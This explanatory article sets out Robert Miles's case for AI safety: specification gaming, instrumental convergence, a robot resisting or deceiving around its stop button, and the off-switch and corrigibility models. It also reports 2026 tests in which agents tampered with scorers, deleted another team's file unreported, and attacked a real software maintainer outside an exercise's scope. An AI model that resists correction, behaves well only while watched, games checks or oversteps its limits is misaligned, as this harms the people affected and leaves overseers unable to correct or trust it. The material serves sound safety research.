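# Robert Miles on why you should care about AI safety (Towards Data Science Podcast, 2020)

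## The episode and the argument in outline

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence might cause harm and how people can prevent it. In *Why should I care about AI safety?*, episode 60 of the Towards Data Science podcast, Jeremie Harris interviews Robert Miles about the subject. Miles explains AI safety research to the general public on YouTube. The episode came out on 2 December 2020 and runs for 45 minutes and 29 seconds.

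Harris opens his notes for the episode by asking when AI systems will be better than people at AI research. He writes that nobody knows, though some people have made educated guesses, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He then describes a common hypothesis that once AI systems are better than people at improving their own performance, at least some of them will probably do it, and each improvement will make the system better at making the next. Harris writes that "no one really has a clue" where this leads, but that if there is a good chance that people will build such systems, they ought to think hard about how. He lists the topics of the conversation as how Miles was thinking about AI safety, what AI means for the course of human evolution, and the biggest challenges in "taming advanced AI".

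No transcript of the episode seems to exist, so Miles's reasoning at the time has to come from these notes and from two fully transcribed interviews from the following six months. The first, *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021), came out on 13 January on Ben Byford's Machine Ethics podcast. Byford and Miles recorded it about a month after the Harris episode appeared, so Miles's views are unlikely to have changed much. The second, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), is a conversation with Spencer Greenberg from 23 May.

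### Miles, Harris and the podcast

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, according to Soroush Pour in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. He makes videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and for his own channel about AI safety. By the end of 2020 he had been doing this for more than five years. He also has a podcast in which he reads aloud the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of research in the field. He helps research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explain their work.

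Miles explained on Clearer Thinking why he chose YouTube. People like to name the most respectable source they can get away with, he said, so they cite a book when they have only read a summary of it or watched a video about it. (He admits to doing this himself.) This makes books look more influential than they are, and videos less, so people with research to explain neglect YouTube. Those who do use it have to accept "a bit of a status hit". Miles earns nothing from YouTube. His income comes from supporters on Patreon and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so he can publish slowly and doesn't have to chase views. Even so, some of his technical videos had close to a million views by then, which astonished Greenberg but didn't surprise Miles at all.

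It bothered Miles that viewers enjoyed the videos and then went on with their lives. In 2021 he was building a chat community on Discord to give them somewhere to go next. A bot there called Stampy brings in questions from the YouTube comments, members draft answers, and the bot posts an answer once enough members have voted for it. Votes from people whose own answers have done well count for more.

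According to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Jeremie Harris*, Harris researched quantum mechanics before founding SharpestMinds, a mentorship company for people who want to work in AI. Its students pay nothing until they have a job. Harris hosted the podcast for Towards Data Science, an online publication about AI and machine learning with over 20 million monthly views.

The podcast turned towards safety only weeks before Miles appeared. On 8 October 2020, in the notes to Towards Data Science's *Emerging problems in machine learning* (2020), Harris announced that the coming year would be about the risks of advanced AI and what it means to build AI "aligned with human values". The guest that day was his brother Edouard, who was working with him on AI safety projects. Rohin Shah, who runs the newsletter that Miles reads aloud, followed on 28 October. The notes to Towards Data Science's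 *Effective altruism, AI safety, and learning human preferences* (2020) introduce Shah's subject with a thought experiment in which a visitor can infer a good deal about what someone values from a room they have arranged with great care. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another alignment researcher, was also a guest shortly before Miles.

Miles spoke to an audience of data scientists who had heard a few technical researchers discuss AI safety and who might well have wondered why it concerned them. Harris continued to cover the subject afterwards. A month later, his interview with the policy researcher Helen Toner came with a long companion article, Harris's *The strategic and security implications of AI* (2021). The Miles episode seems never to have had such an article. Later guests included Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, and two prominent sceptics, Melanie Mitchell and Oren Etzioni.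 By October 2022, when the notes to Towards Data Science's *New Research* (2022) appeared, Harris and his brother had co-founded an AI safety company, Gladstone AI. A week later he closed the series with Towards Data Science's *TDS Podcast Finale* (2022) and moved to a new podcast under the company's name.

### Agents and utility functions

Miles's argument is about AI systems that are agents, meaning that they have a goal and choose actions to further it. In his conversation with Byford, Miles began with the example of a thermostat. Its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its actions are turning on the heating or the air conditioning. If someone warms the room past the set point, the thermostat counteracts the change. Miles grants that describing a thermostat as an agent is of little use, since describing its wiring explains it just as well, but it is the simplest thing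 the idea applies to.

A chess program playing white is a better example. Its goal is to checkmate the black king, and its actions are moves on the board. Its play is much easier to predict from its goal than from its code. Systems that act outside games can be described the same way, though their actions might be network messages or motor commands.

Theorists describe exactly what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. On Clearer Thinking, Miles gave a very simple example for a robot whose job is to fetch tea. A world with a cup of tea on the desk scores 1, and every other world scores 0. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the result of each action it could take, then takes the action whose predicted result scores highest.

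Predictions are uncertain, so in practice the agent has to work with averages. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

where *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(*s*) is the outcome's utility. Suppose that boiling the kettle gives the robot a 90% chance of getting tea onto the desk, and that taking a colleague's cup gives it a 95% chance. The first plan scores 0.9 and the second 0.95, so the robot takes the colleague's cup. The colleague's annoyance doesn't come into it, because the utility function has no term for it.

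Miles acknowledges that this is idealised. "Nothing in the real world actually behaves this way," he told Greenberg, but much of the thinking about AI systems relies on the simplification. He also points out that a system can model the world, score outcomes and pick actions without being conscious. He would prefer people to build systems that aren't conscious, if they have the choice, because otherwise they would have to ask whether it was ethical to turn a faulty system off.

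### Narrow and general AI

A chess program whose goal is to win is no threat to anybody, however well it plays. Miles explains this with the difference between narrow and general AI. He treats them as two ends of a scale that measures the range of tasks and settings a system can act in. Stockfish, a chess program, is at the narrow end. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is somewhat more general because the same algorithm can learn chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) equally well. DeepMind's MuZero is more general still because it also plays Atari video games at a superhuman level.

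Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is at the far end. Miles suggests thinking of it as a narrow system whose domain is physical reality. Some people tell him that AGI is impossible, and he agrees that no system could do well in every conceivable environment, since actions would have no reliable results in a completely chaotic one. But an AGI would only have to work in this universe, which is orderly and where past experience is a fairly good guide.

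Miles uses running a company as an example of why someone would want such a system. A good chief executive has to take in all kinds of information, build detailed models of the world and predict how people will behave. It is hard to see how anyone could train a system to do this well without also giving it most other human abilities. Miles also suggests, in what he labels as speculation, that intelligence might have a threshold similar to one in programming languages. A language that gains features one at a time will at some point become able to express any program that any other language can. If intelligence has a similar threshold, the easiest way to make something that can do almost anything would be to make something that can do everything.

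This sounds like science fiction, and Miles often hears that complaint. He replies that most predictions in science fiction fail, but every important prediction that came true sounded like science fiction at first. Sounding like science fiction is therefore no guide to whether a claim is true, and one has to look at the technology.

How much people could lose in a conflict with an AI system depends on how general the system is. Miles would certainly lose to a DeepMind program at Go, but he would lose only the game, because the program's world is limited to the board. If a system's domain is the whole world, that domain includes its operators, their plans and the off switch.

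### Alignment and control

An older name for the difficulty is the control problem, meaning the problem of keeping an AGI under control. Miles dislikes the phrase because it implies that people could do so. He thinks that trying to contain or outwit a superintelligent system whose goals differ from people's is a losing strategy. He prefers to speak of alignment, which he calls a slight shift in framing. It means making an AI system's goals match what people want, so that nobody has to restrain it and people only have to tell it their preferences.

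Miles says that controlling a superintelligence looks very hard, though not impossible, and that it would be nice not to have to try. With stakes this high, he wants a method that people can be confident in, and containment doesn't interest him because it is "so far from guaranteed to succeed".

On the question of whose goals the system should match, Miles concentrates on the simplest case, with one artificial agent and one person. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you would want. Real systems would have to answer to many people who disagree, and there might be many such systems. Miles accepts that this is harder and that solving the simple case would not solve it. But he regards the simple case as a necessary first step, because he sees little hope of getting a machine to work out humanity's values if nobody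 can get it to work out those of one person in the room.

Miles uses the term AI safety very broadly, and alignment is only one part of it. He compares it to nuclear safety, which covers everything from a laboratory worker's slow exposure to radiation to power-station meltdowns and the spread of weapons. In his conversation with Byford, Miles divided the field along two lines, near-term or long-term and accident or misuse, and said that near-term and long-term could also stand for narrow and general AI. The safety of self-driving cars is a near-term accident issue, and what corporations do with people's data is a near-term misuse issue. Long-term misuse would mean the wrong people getting hold of AGI. Miles thought this was "not really an issue" at the time, because nobody, well-meaning or otherwise, would have been able to make an AGI do what they intended. He is most concerned about long-term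 accidents.

### The steps of the argument

Miles makes a short case and a longer one for working on AI safety. In the short case, which he gave on Clearer Thinking, he says that AI systems will grow more capable and people will give them more responsibility, so the details of how they work will have a very large effect on the future. Nobody has a convincing technical argument that the current approach leads to systems that act safely. AI safety research is needed to produce one, whether or not anyone can show that disaster is likely.

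Miles does, however, think that a bad outcome is the default. His reasons are spread over both interviews, and in order they come to this:

1. People will probably build general AI, sooner or later.
2. The goal they give it will probably differ from what they want. Human values are complicated, and a system can meet a stated goal in a way its author did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming.
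3. Intelligence will not repair the goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a cleverer system only becomes better at pursuing the goal it already has.
4. Such a system will tend to resist correction. Whatever it wants, it is less likely to get it if someone switches it off or rewrites its goal. This is one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means.
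5. People therefore have to do the work beforehand, and they may have less time than they expect if AI systems begin to improve AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

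## Why an AI may pursue the wrong goal, and why intelligence does not fix it

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, became the standard example of specification gaming. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the reward they used was the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Researchers often call this behaviour reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*,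 defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

The boat also illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once someone starts aiming for it. The score was a fair guide to how well someone was racing until an agent set out to raise it by any means. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg gave the examples of companies that set revenue targets for salespeople, who then make deals that bring in money but hardly any profit, and schools that set entrance tests, which applicants learn to game. Miles agreed and said a test is a good guide to what pupils know until they start studying the test, and then it may only show who is good at taking tests.

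Miles thinks larger goals fail in the same way, because "the thing you said is not the thing you meant". Human happiness, for example, is a good goal up to a point, but the world in which people are happiest might be one where everyone is on a heroin drip. Byford suggested a goal that doesn't involve people, predicting tomorrow's weather. Miles replied that a narrow system can do that job, and that giving it to an AGI would probably be apocalyptic. More sensors make for better forecasts, so the AGI would treat any ground without a sensor as wasted. If its goal were long-run accuracy, it would also try to make the weather more predictable, and people are very unpredictable. He allowed that a system whose only goal was ever the next day's forecast might be all right.

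### What the goal leaves out

Miles expects a wrong goal to end badly mainly because nearly everything trades off against nearly everything else. Money, time, matter and energy are limited, and a more intelligent agent has more ways to turn one thing into another. He imagines a company owner who builds an AI system whose utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, is the balance of one bank account. The owner also cares about family and staying alive, but the function includes neither. In almost any tolerable world, the system could sacrifice something to add a little to the account, and a system that really maximises the balance will look for every such sacrifice.

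In a simple model, an agent divides a fixed stock of resources *R* between its goal, *g*, and everything else, *e*, so that *g* + *e* = *R*. If its utility is just *g*, the agent does best when *g* = *R*, which leaves *e* at zero.

The owner could add the missing items to the function. Miles says that people often design rewards this way: they fix what a system does wrong, then watch it again. But if the system protects the 20 things that the owner values most, the 21st is "still fair game", and the system will probably destroy it in pursuit of the rest. In the model, the agent sets aside what the 20 protected items require and takes whatever remains.

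This argument is weaker when the thing left out of the goal helps achieve it. A system that cares only about the balance will treat customers well as long as they are its best source of money. The argument also assumes an ideal maximiser. Miles replies that the problem grows as real systems get closer to that ideal. Greenberg compares this to steering a car, which matters far more at 150 miles an hour than at five.

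Miles is reluctant to say what such a system would do because, he says, any particular example sounds silly and is probably not the plan the system would choose. So he relies on a more general claim, which Greenberg put to him and he accepted, that a system could reach a stated goal in a great many ways that the goal's author would hate, and nobody knows that it will avoid them all.

### Limiting the goal

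Greenberg asked whether a cap would help. The owner could tell the system to get a million dollars into the account and not to care about any more than that:

*U* = min(balance, $1,000,000)

Miles replied that the cap gives the system no reason to prefer one way of reaching a million to another, and the ways still include theft and an enormous loan. He also argued that a real agent can never be sure its plan will work, so it has to maximise expected utility, and the cap does not limit how far it will go to make success more certain.

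Some figures, which are not Miles's, make the second reply clearer. Suppose an ordinary plan, such as running the business well, has a 0.99 chance of reaching the cap, while an extreme plan, such as seizing far more money than the system needs, has a 0.9999 chance. Failing to reach the cap counts as zero.

| Plan | Chance of reaching the cap | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 990,000 |
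| Extreme | 0.9999 | 999,900 |

The agent picks the extreme plan for an extra 9,900. Miles expects a capped system either to overshoot by a huge margin or to build machine after machine to check that the million is really there.

The owner could subtract a penalty for harm, and any penalty above 9,900 on the extreme plan would reverse the choice. But the utility function would then have to include a definition of the harm, which the owner could not write down in the first place. The owner could instead tell the agent to accept any plan that scores above 980,000. Both plans pass, and Miles's first reply applies again, because nothing steers the agent towards the ordinary one.

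Another proposal is to penalise the system for changing the world too much. In Miles's example of a tea-fetching robot, a robot that has to leave everything as it found it won't knock over a vase on the way to the kitchen, but it will also try to stop a colleague from making coffee, because that changes things too. It works better to penalise differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing is a bad standard for a system driving a car at 70 miles an hour. Somebody also has to decide which changes matter. Miles wouldn't care if a robot came back from an errand with a different ten-pound note, but he would care if it replaced something of sentimental value with an identical copy. He thinks a system able to tell these cases apart would understand human values well enough to do something cleverer than minimise change.

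### Learning the goal from people

Nobody can write a program by hand that reliably tells cats from dogs, so programmers collect labelled pictures and have a machine learning system work out the difference. Miles suggests that goals might be learned the same way. People can't define what they want, but they can say whether they like a given outcome. A system could learn to predict their answers and use the predictions as its utility function. People then wouldn't have to list everything they value in advance, since the examples can contain values that nobody thought to name.

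However, human behaviour is hard to learn from because people make mistakes. Miles gives the example of a cyclist who flies off a bike and lands face first. An observer that assumes people always act sensibly would conclude that the cyclist wanted to crash.

A more serious problem is that a learned goal can go wrong in situations unlike the training data. Miles explains this with a well-known pair of images. An image classifier labels the first a panda with about 60% confidence. Researchers then add a faint pattern that looks like static. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Miles worries that such a small departure from ordinary pictures produced a completely wrong answer, and that the classifier's confidence was probably higher than it had been for any real gibbon.

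The researchers chose that static carefully to fool the classifier, and most static would have done nothing. An agent that seeks the highest possible score on a learned goal runs the same kind of search. If some strange situation scores higher than anything good, the agent will tend to find it, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Miles says that when people ask a classifier for the most dog-like image possible, the result looks nothing like a dog. A powerful agent would also change the world it acts in, so examples from before it existed would become a worse and worse guide. Miles therefore favours systems that start out unsure of their goal and keep learning from people as they act. This approach is also relevant to whether they would accept correction.

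### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) against counting on a sufficiently intelligent system to see that its goal is bad and give it up. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final (or terminal) goal, meaning one that an agent has for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal.

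The argument is that an agent can use facts about the world to predict the results of its actions, but not to determine which result to want. An agent that learns more therefore gets better at reaching its goal without gaining any reason to replace it. Bostrom's definition is also compatible with belief in objective moral truths. He argues that even if such truths would motivate every fully rational being, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

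The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that an intelligent system is likely to have a bad goal. That likelihood depends on how people build and train the system, and they won't pick goals at random. The thesis is a reply to people who think intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but the argument that the goal will probably be wrong depends on how difficult it is to specify and learn goals.

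### Knowing what people meant

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a guest on Harris's podcast in April 2021, has made two arguments against this picture. Her *New York Times* essay *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019) discusses Stuart Russell's example of a climate system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. She found it implausible that a machine could be generally more intelligent than humans and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) challenges the orthogonality thesis itself. In people, she wrote, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and a common-sense understanding of the world, and it isn't at all clear that these can be separated. If they can't be separated, it may make no sense to talk of attaching a superhuman intellect to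 an arbitrary goal.

Language models have since strengthened her first argument. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge about as well as most people whether an outcome was good. Someone who asks a current model to raise a company's bank balance doesn't need to tell it not to commit fraud. The problem in Miles's examples is largely no longer that the AI misunderstands the request.

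The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. Greenberg's salespeople know that the company wants profit, but they chase revenue because their bonuses depend on it. Similarly, an AI system's model of the world could include its operators' wishes without those wishes affecting how it scores outcomes. The climate system might understand exactly what people meant and still keep pursuing the goal it already had.

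This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding is enough, but it doesn't prove that the systems people actually make will understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it. Developers train language models to act on what users mean, so understanding the request is part of how these systems get rewarded. The reply also does little to answer Mitchell's second argument. Her evidence comes from human minds, which are only one kind of mind, but Bostrom's argument is philosophical and doesn't show how easily a system could have the understanding without the motivation in practice. We can only learn that by observing real systems.

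### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task while completing it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

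Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Training evidently makes a large difference, since the rates would not vary this much if capable models cheated whenever someone gave them a goal. The best systems now do what the task's author intended almost every time.

Instructions also reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0%. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, lowered it to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the warnings than without them. Agents also searched the web for answers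 less and probed the test's infrastructure more. This looks like Miles's account of patching a goal, in which each fix closes one route and leaves the others open.

AI agents respond to example as well as instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with no teammate's work to copy. Some might have taken this assurance as permission. But after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent with a fixed goal would need a teammate's example only to learn how to cheat, so these systems seem to pick up part of their goal from their surroundings.

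None of this shows whether a model that cheats understands that it is cheating. Some models clearly did understand this in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI defined cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the exercise, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

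### The AISI incident

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to compromise an unrelated software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI also cautioned that its own test design was partly responsible for the incident.

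During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident without internet access to find out whether this was an honest mistake. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. Once they had added about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When allowed to carry on with all 16, it still attacked in all 25 trials. Adding a section that told it not to attack cut this to 3 of 25.

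Other models had the same gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

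Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
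| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release, though GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

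Whether these are wrong goals or poor judgement matters to Miles's argument, because a more intelligent system ought to have better judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names a problem of each kind: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. That argument already assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

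If the model had made an honest mistake, it should have corrected it as the evidence came in. But a pure maximiser of the kind Miles describes would not need excuses, because it could accept that the maintainer was real and attack anyway. Concern about harming a stranger seems to have influenced the model's choices, but less than finishing the task did, if its written reasoning reflects what drove those choices, which is hard to verify. The model also responded far more to an explicit prohibition than to facts that made the harm obvious, as one would expect if it gave weight to its instructions and little to what they left out. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that ended in a completed task, though their evidence for this is indirect. They rule out a lack of general ability as the explanation, because Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than less capable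 Anthropic models.

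## Why a capable system may resist being corrected

When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually switch it off, change something and try again. Miles doesn't expect this to work on a general agent with the wrong goal. Such an agent could see the correction coming and would judge it bad by the standards of its current goal. To resist, it would only need to be able to tell what helps or hinders that goal, even if it had no fear of death or love of power.

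### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Miles's example on Clearer Thinking was money. The head of a company probably doesn't value a bank balance in itself, and a huge balance would be useless if everything else in the world were gone. But more money would help people whether they want to cure cancer, win a marathon or collect stamps, so you can predict that a stranger will be pleased to get some even if you don't know what they will do with it.

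Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will want some of the same means, because those means are useful for so many ends. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have such tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a shorter version for a 2008 conference, he applied the argument to a robot that only plays chess. The robot would resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them makes almost any goal easier to reach.

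A capable system would also protect its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it used to want, so it has good reason to prevent the change in the first place.

Miles makes the same point with a hypothetical pill that would make a parent want only to kill their children, and would leave them perfectly satisfied for life once they had done so, even in prison. No parent would take it, because they would judge the offer by their current values. Miles says that an agent that values A can likewise see that if it comes to value B instead, "not much A is going to happen".

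Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which credits Omohundro's pioneering work, introduced the term "instrumental convergence". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have reason to file a tax return whatever else they want, but nobody has a drive to file one. He limits the argument for survival to agents whose goals extend into the future. He adds that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than survival, since a program that can copy itself has little need of any one copy. An agent might also change its goal deliberately, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or has equally powerful rivals.

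### The stop button

Miles uses a tea-fetching robot to show how this leads to conflict. The robot's only goal is to put a cup of tea on the desk. A vase stands in its way, and the owner sees that the robot is about to knock the vase over and runs to press the stop button. The robot can predict that it won't deliver the tea if the owner presses the button, so it will treat the owner's hand as an obstacle and try to keep it away from the button.

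A cleverer robot might never reach that point. Suppose the direct route past the vase has a 98% chance of delivering the tea if nobody interferes, while the careful route has a 95% chance. If the owner would stop the robot half the time on the direct route, that route's chance falls to 49%, so the robot walks carefully round the vase. Once the button stops working, the direct route is better again, and the robot takes it and breaks the vase. Miles calls this an incentive to deceive. While the button works, the owner sees a well-behaved robot and can't tell from watching it what it would do without the button. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal will stop cooperating as soon as it no longer does.

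For this reason, Miles wants AI developers to think like security engineers. Most software has bugs that hardly matter because users seldom run into them, but a misaligned agent would look for them. Restricting the system to answering questions by text doesn't reassure him, because it could still try to persuade the person reading the answers. Having a second AI watch the first doesn't reassure him either. If the watcher is narrow, a general system can defeat it in a way it doesn't understand, such as by unplugging it from the wall, as Greenberg suggested. If the watcher is general, someone has to make sure that it is safe too.

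Greenberg described resistance as something that appears when a system gets smart enough to notice its off button. Miles thought it was better to look at generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can consider only moves and positions on the board, so it can't consider someone pulling the plug or what it would mean to be off. A system that reasons about the whole world can anticipate someone reaching for the plug and plan around it. In Miles's view, generality creates the danger, and greater capability then makes it more likely that people lose to the system.

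### A robot that is unsure of its goal

The tea robot resists because it is certain that tea is all that matters. Miles favours the kind of remedy Stuart Russell has proposed, a system designed to give people what they want but uncertain what that is. A person reaching for the off switch would then give the robot information about its goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, of whom Russell was one, turned this into a mathematical model. A robot has an action in mind whose value to a human, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, the robot's incentive to wait is

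Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average over what the robot believes. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

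Now suppose the robot is 99% sure the action is worth +10, and the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.88, so the robot bypasses the human.

| Robot's choice | 60% sure the action is good | 99% sure the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
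| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a human who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.88 |

The unsure robot would keep waiting for a human who was wrong up to about 43% of the time, while the confident robot would stop once the human was wrong more than about 2% of the time.

A confident robot is sometimes right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would reach the same conclusion, and that is when people most need the switch. Making the robot very unsure creates another problem, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which too much certainty weakens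 the robot's incentive to allow a shutdown and too much uncertainty makes it inefficient.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In this version, a rational AI always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never defers to one who knows less. This is a problem for Miles's purposes, since a superintelligent system would usually know more than its operators. Giving the human more information can even make the AI less willing to defer.

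### Corrigibility

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Corrigibility* (2015), which Thorstad summarises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under their standard, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and stays correctable as it changes.

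Soares and colleagues tried to add a term to an agent's utility function that would make it accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its shutdown button and switching itself off. If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the agent has a reason to block the button, and if it scores higher, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. Making the scores exactly equal removes both reasons, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to repair a broken button, which the stricter standard requires.

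The off-switch game gives a similar result if the human presses the switch at random. Waiting is then worth something between the value of acting and the value of being off, so it can never beat the better of the two. The robot gains by waiting only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the problem arises more generally. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects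 to happen then.

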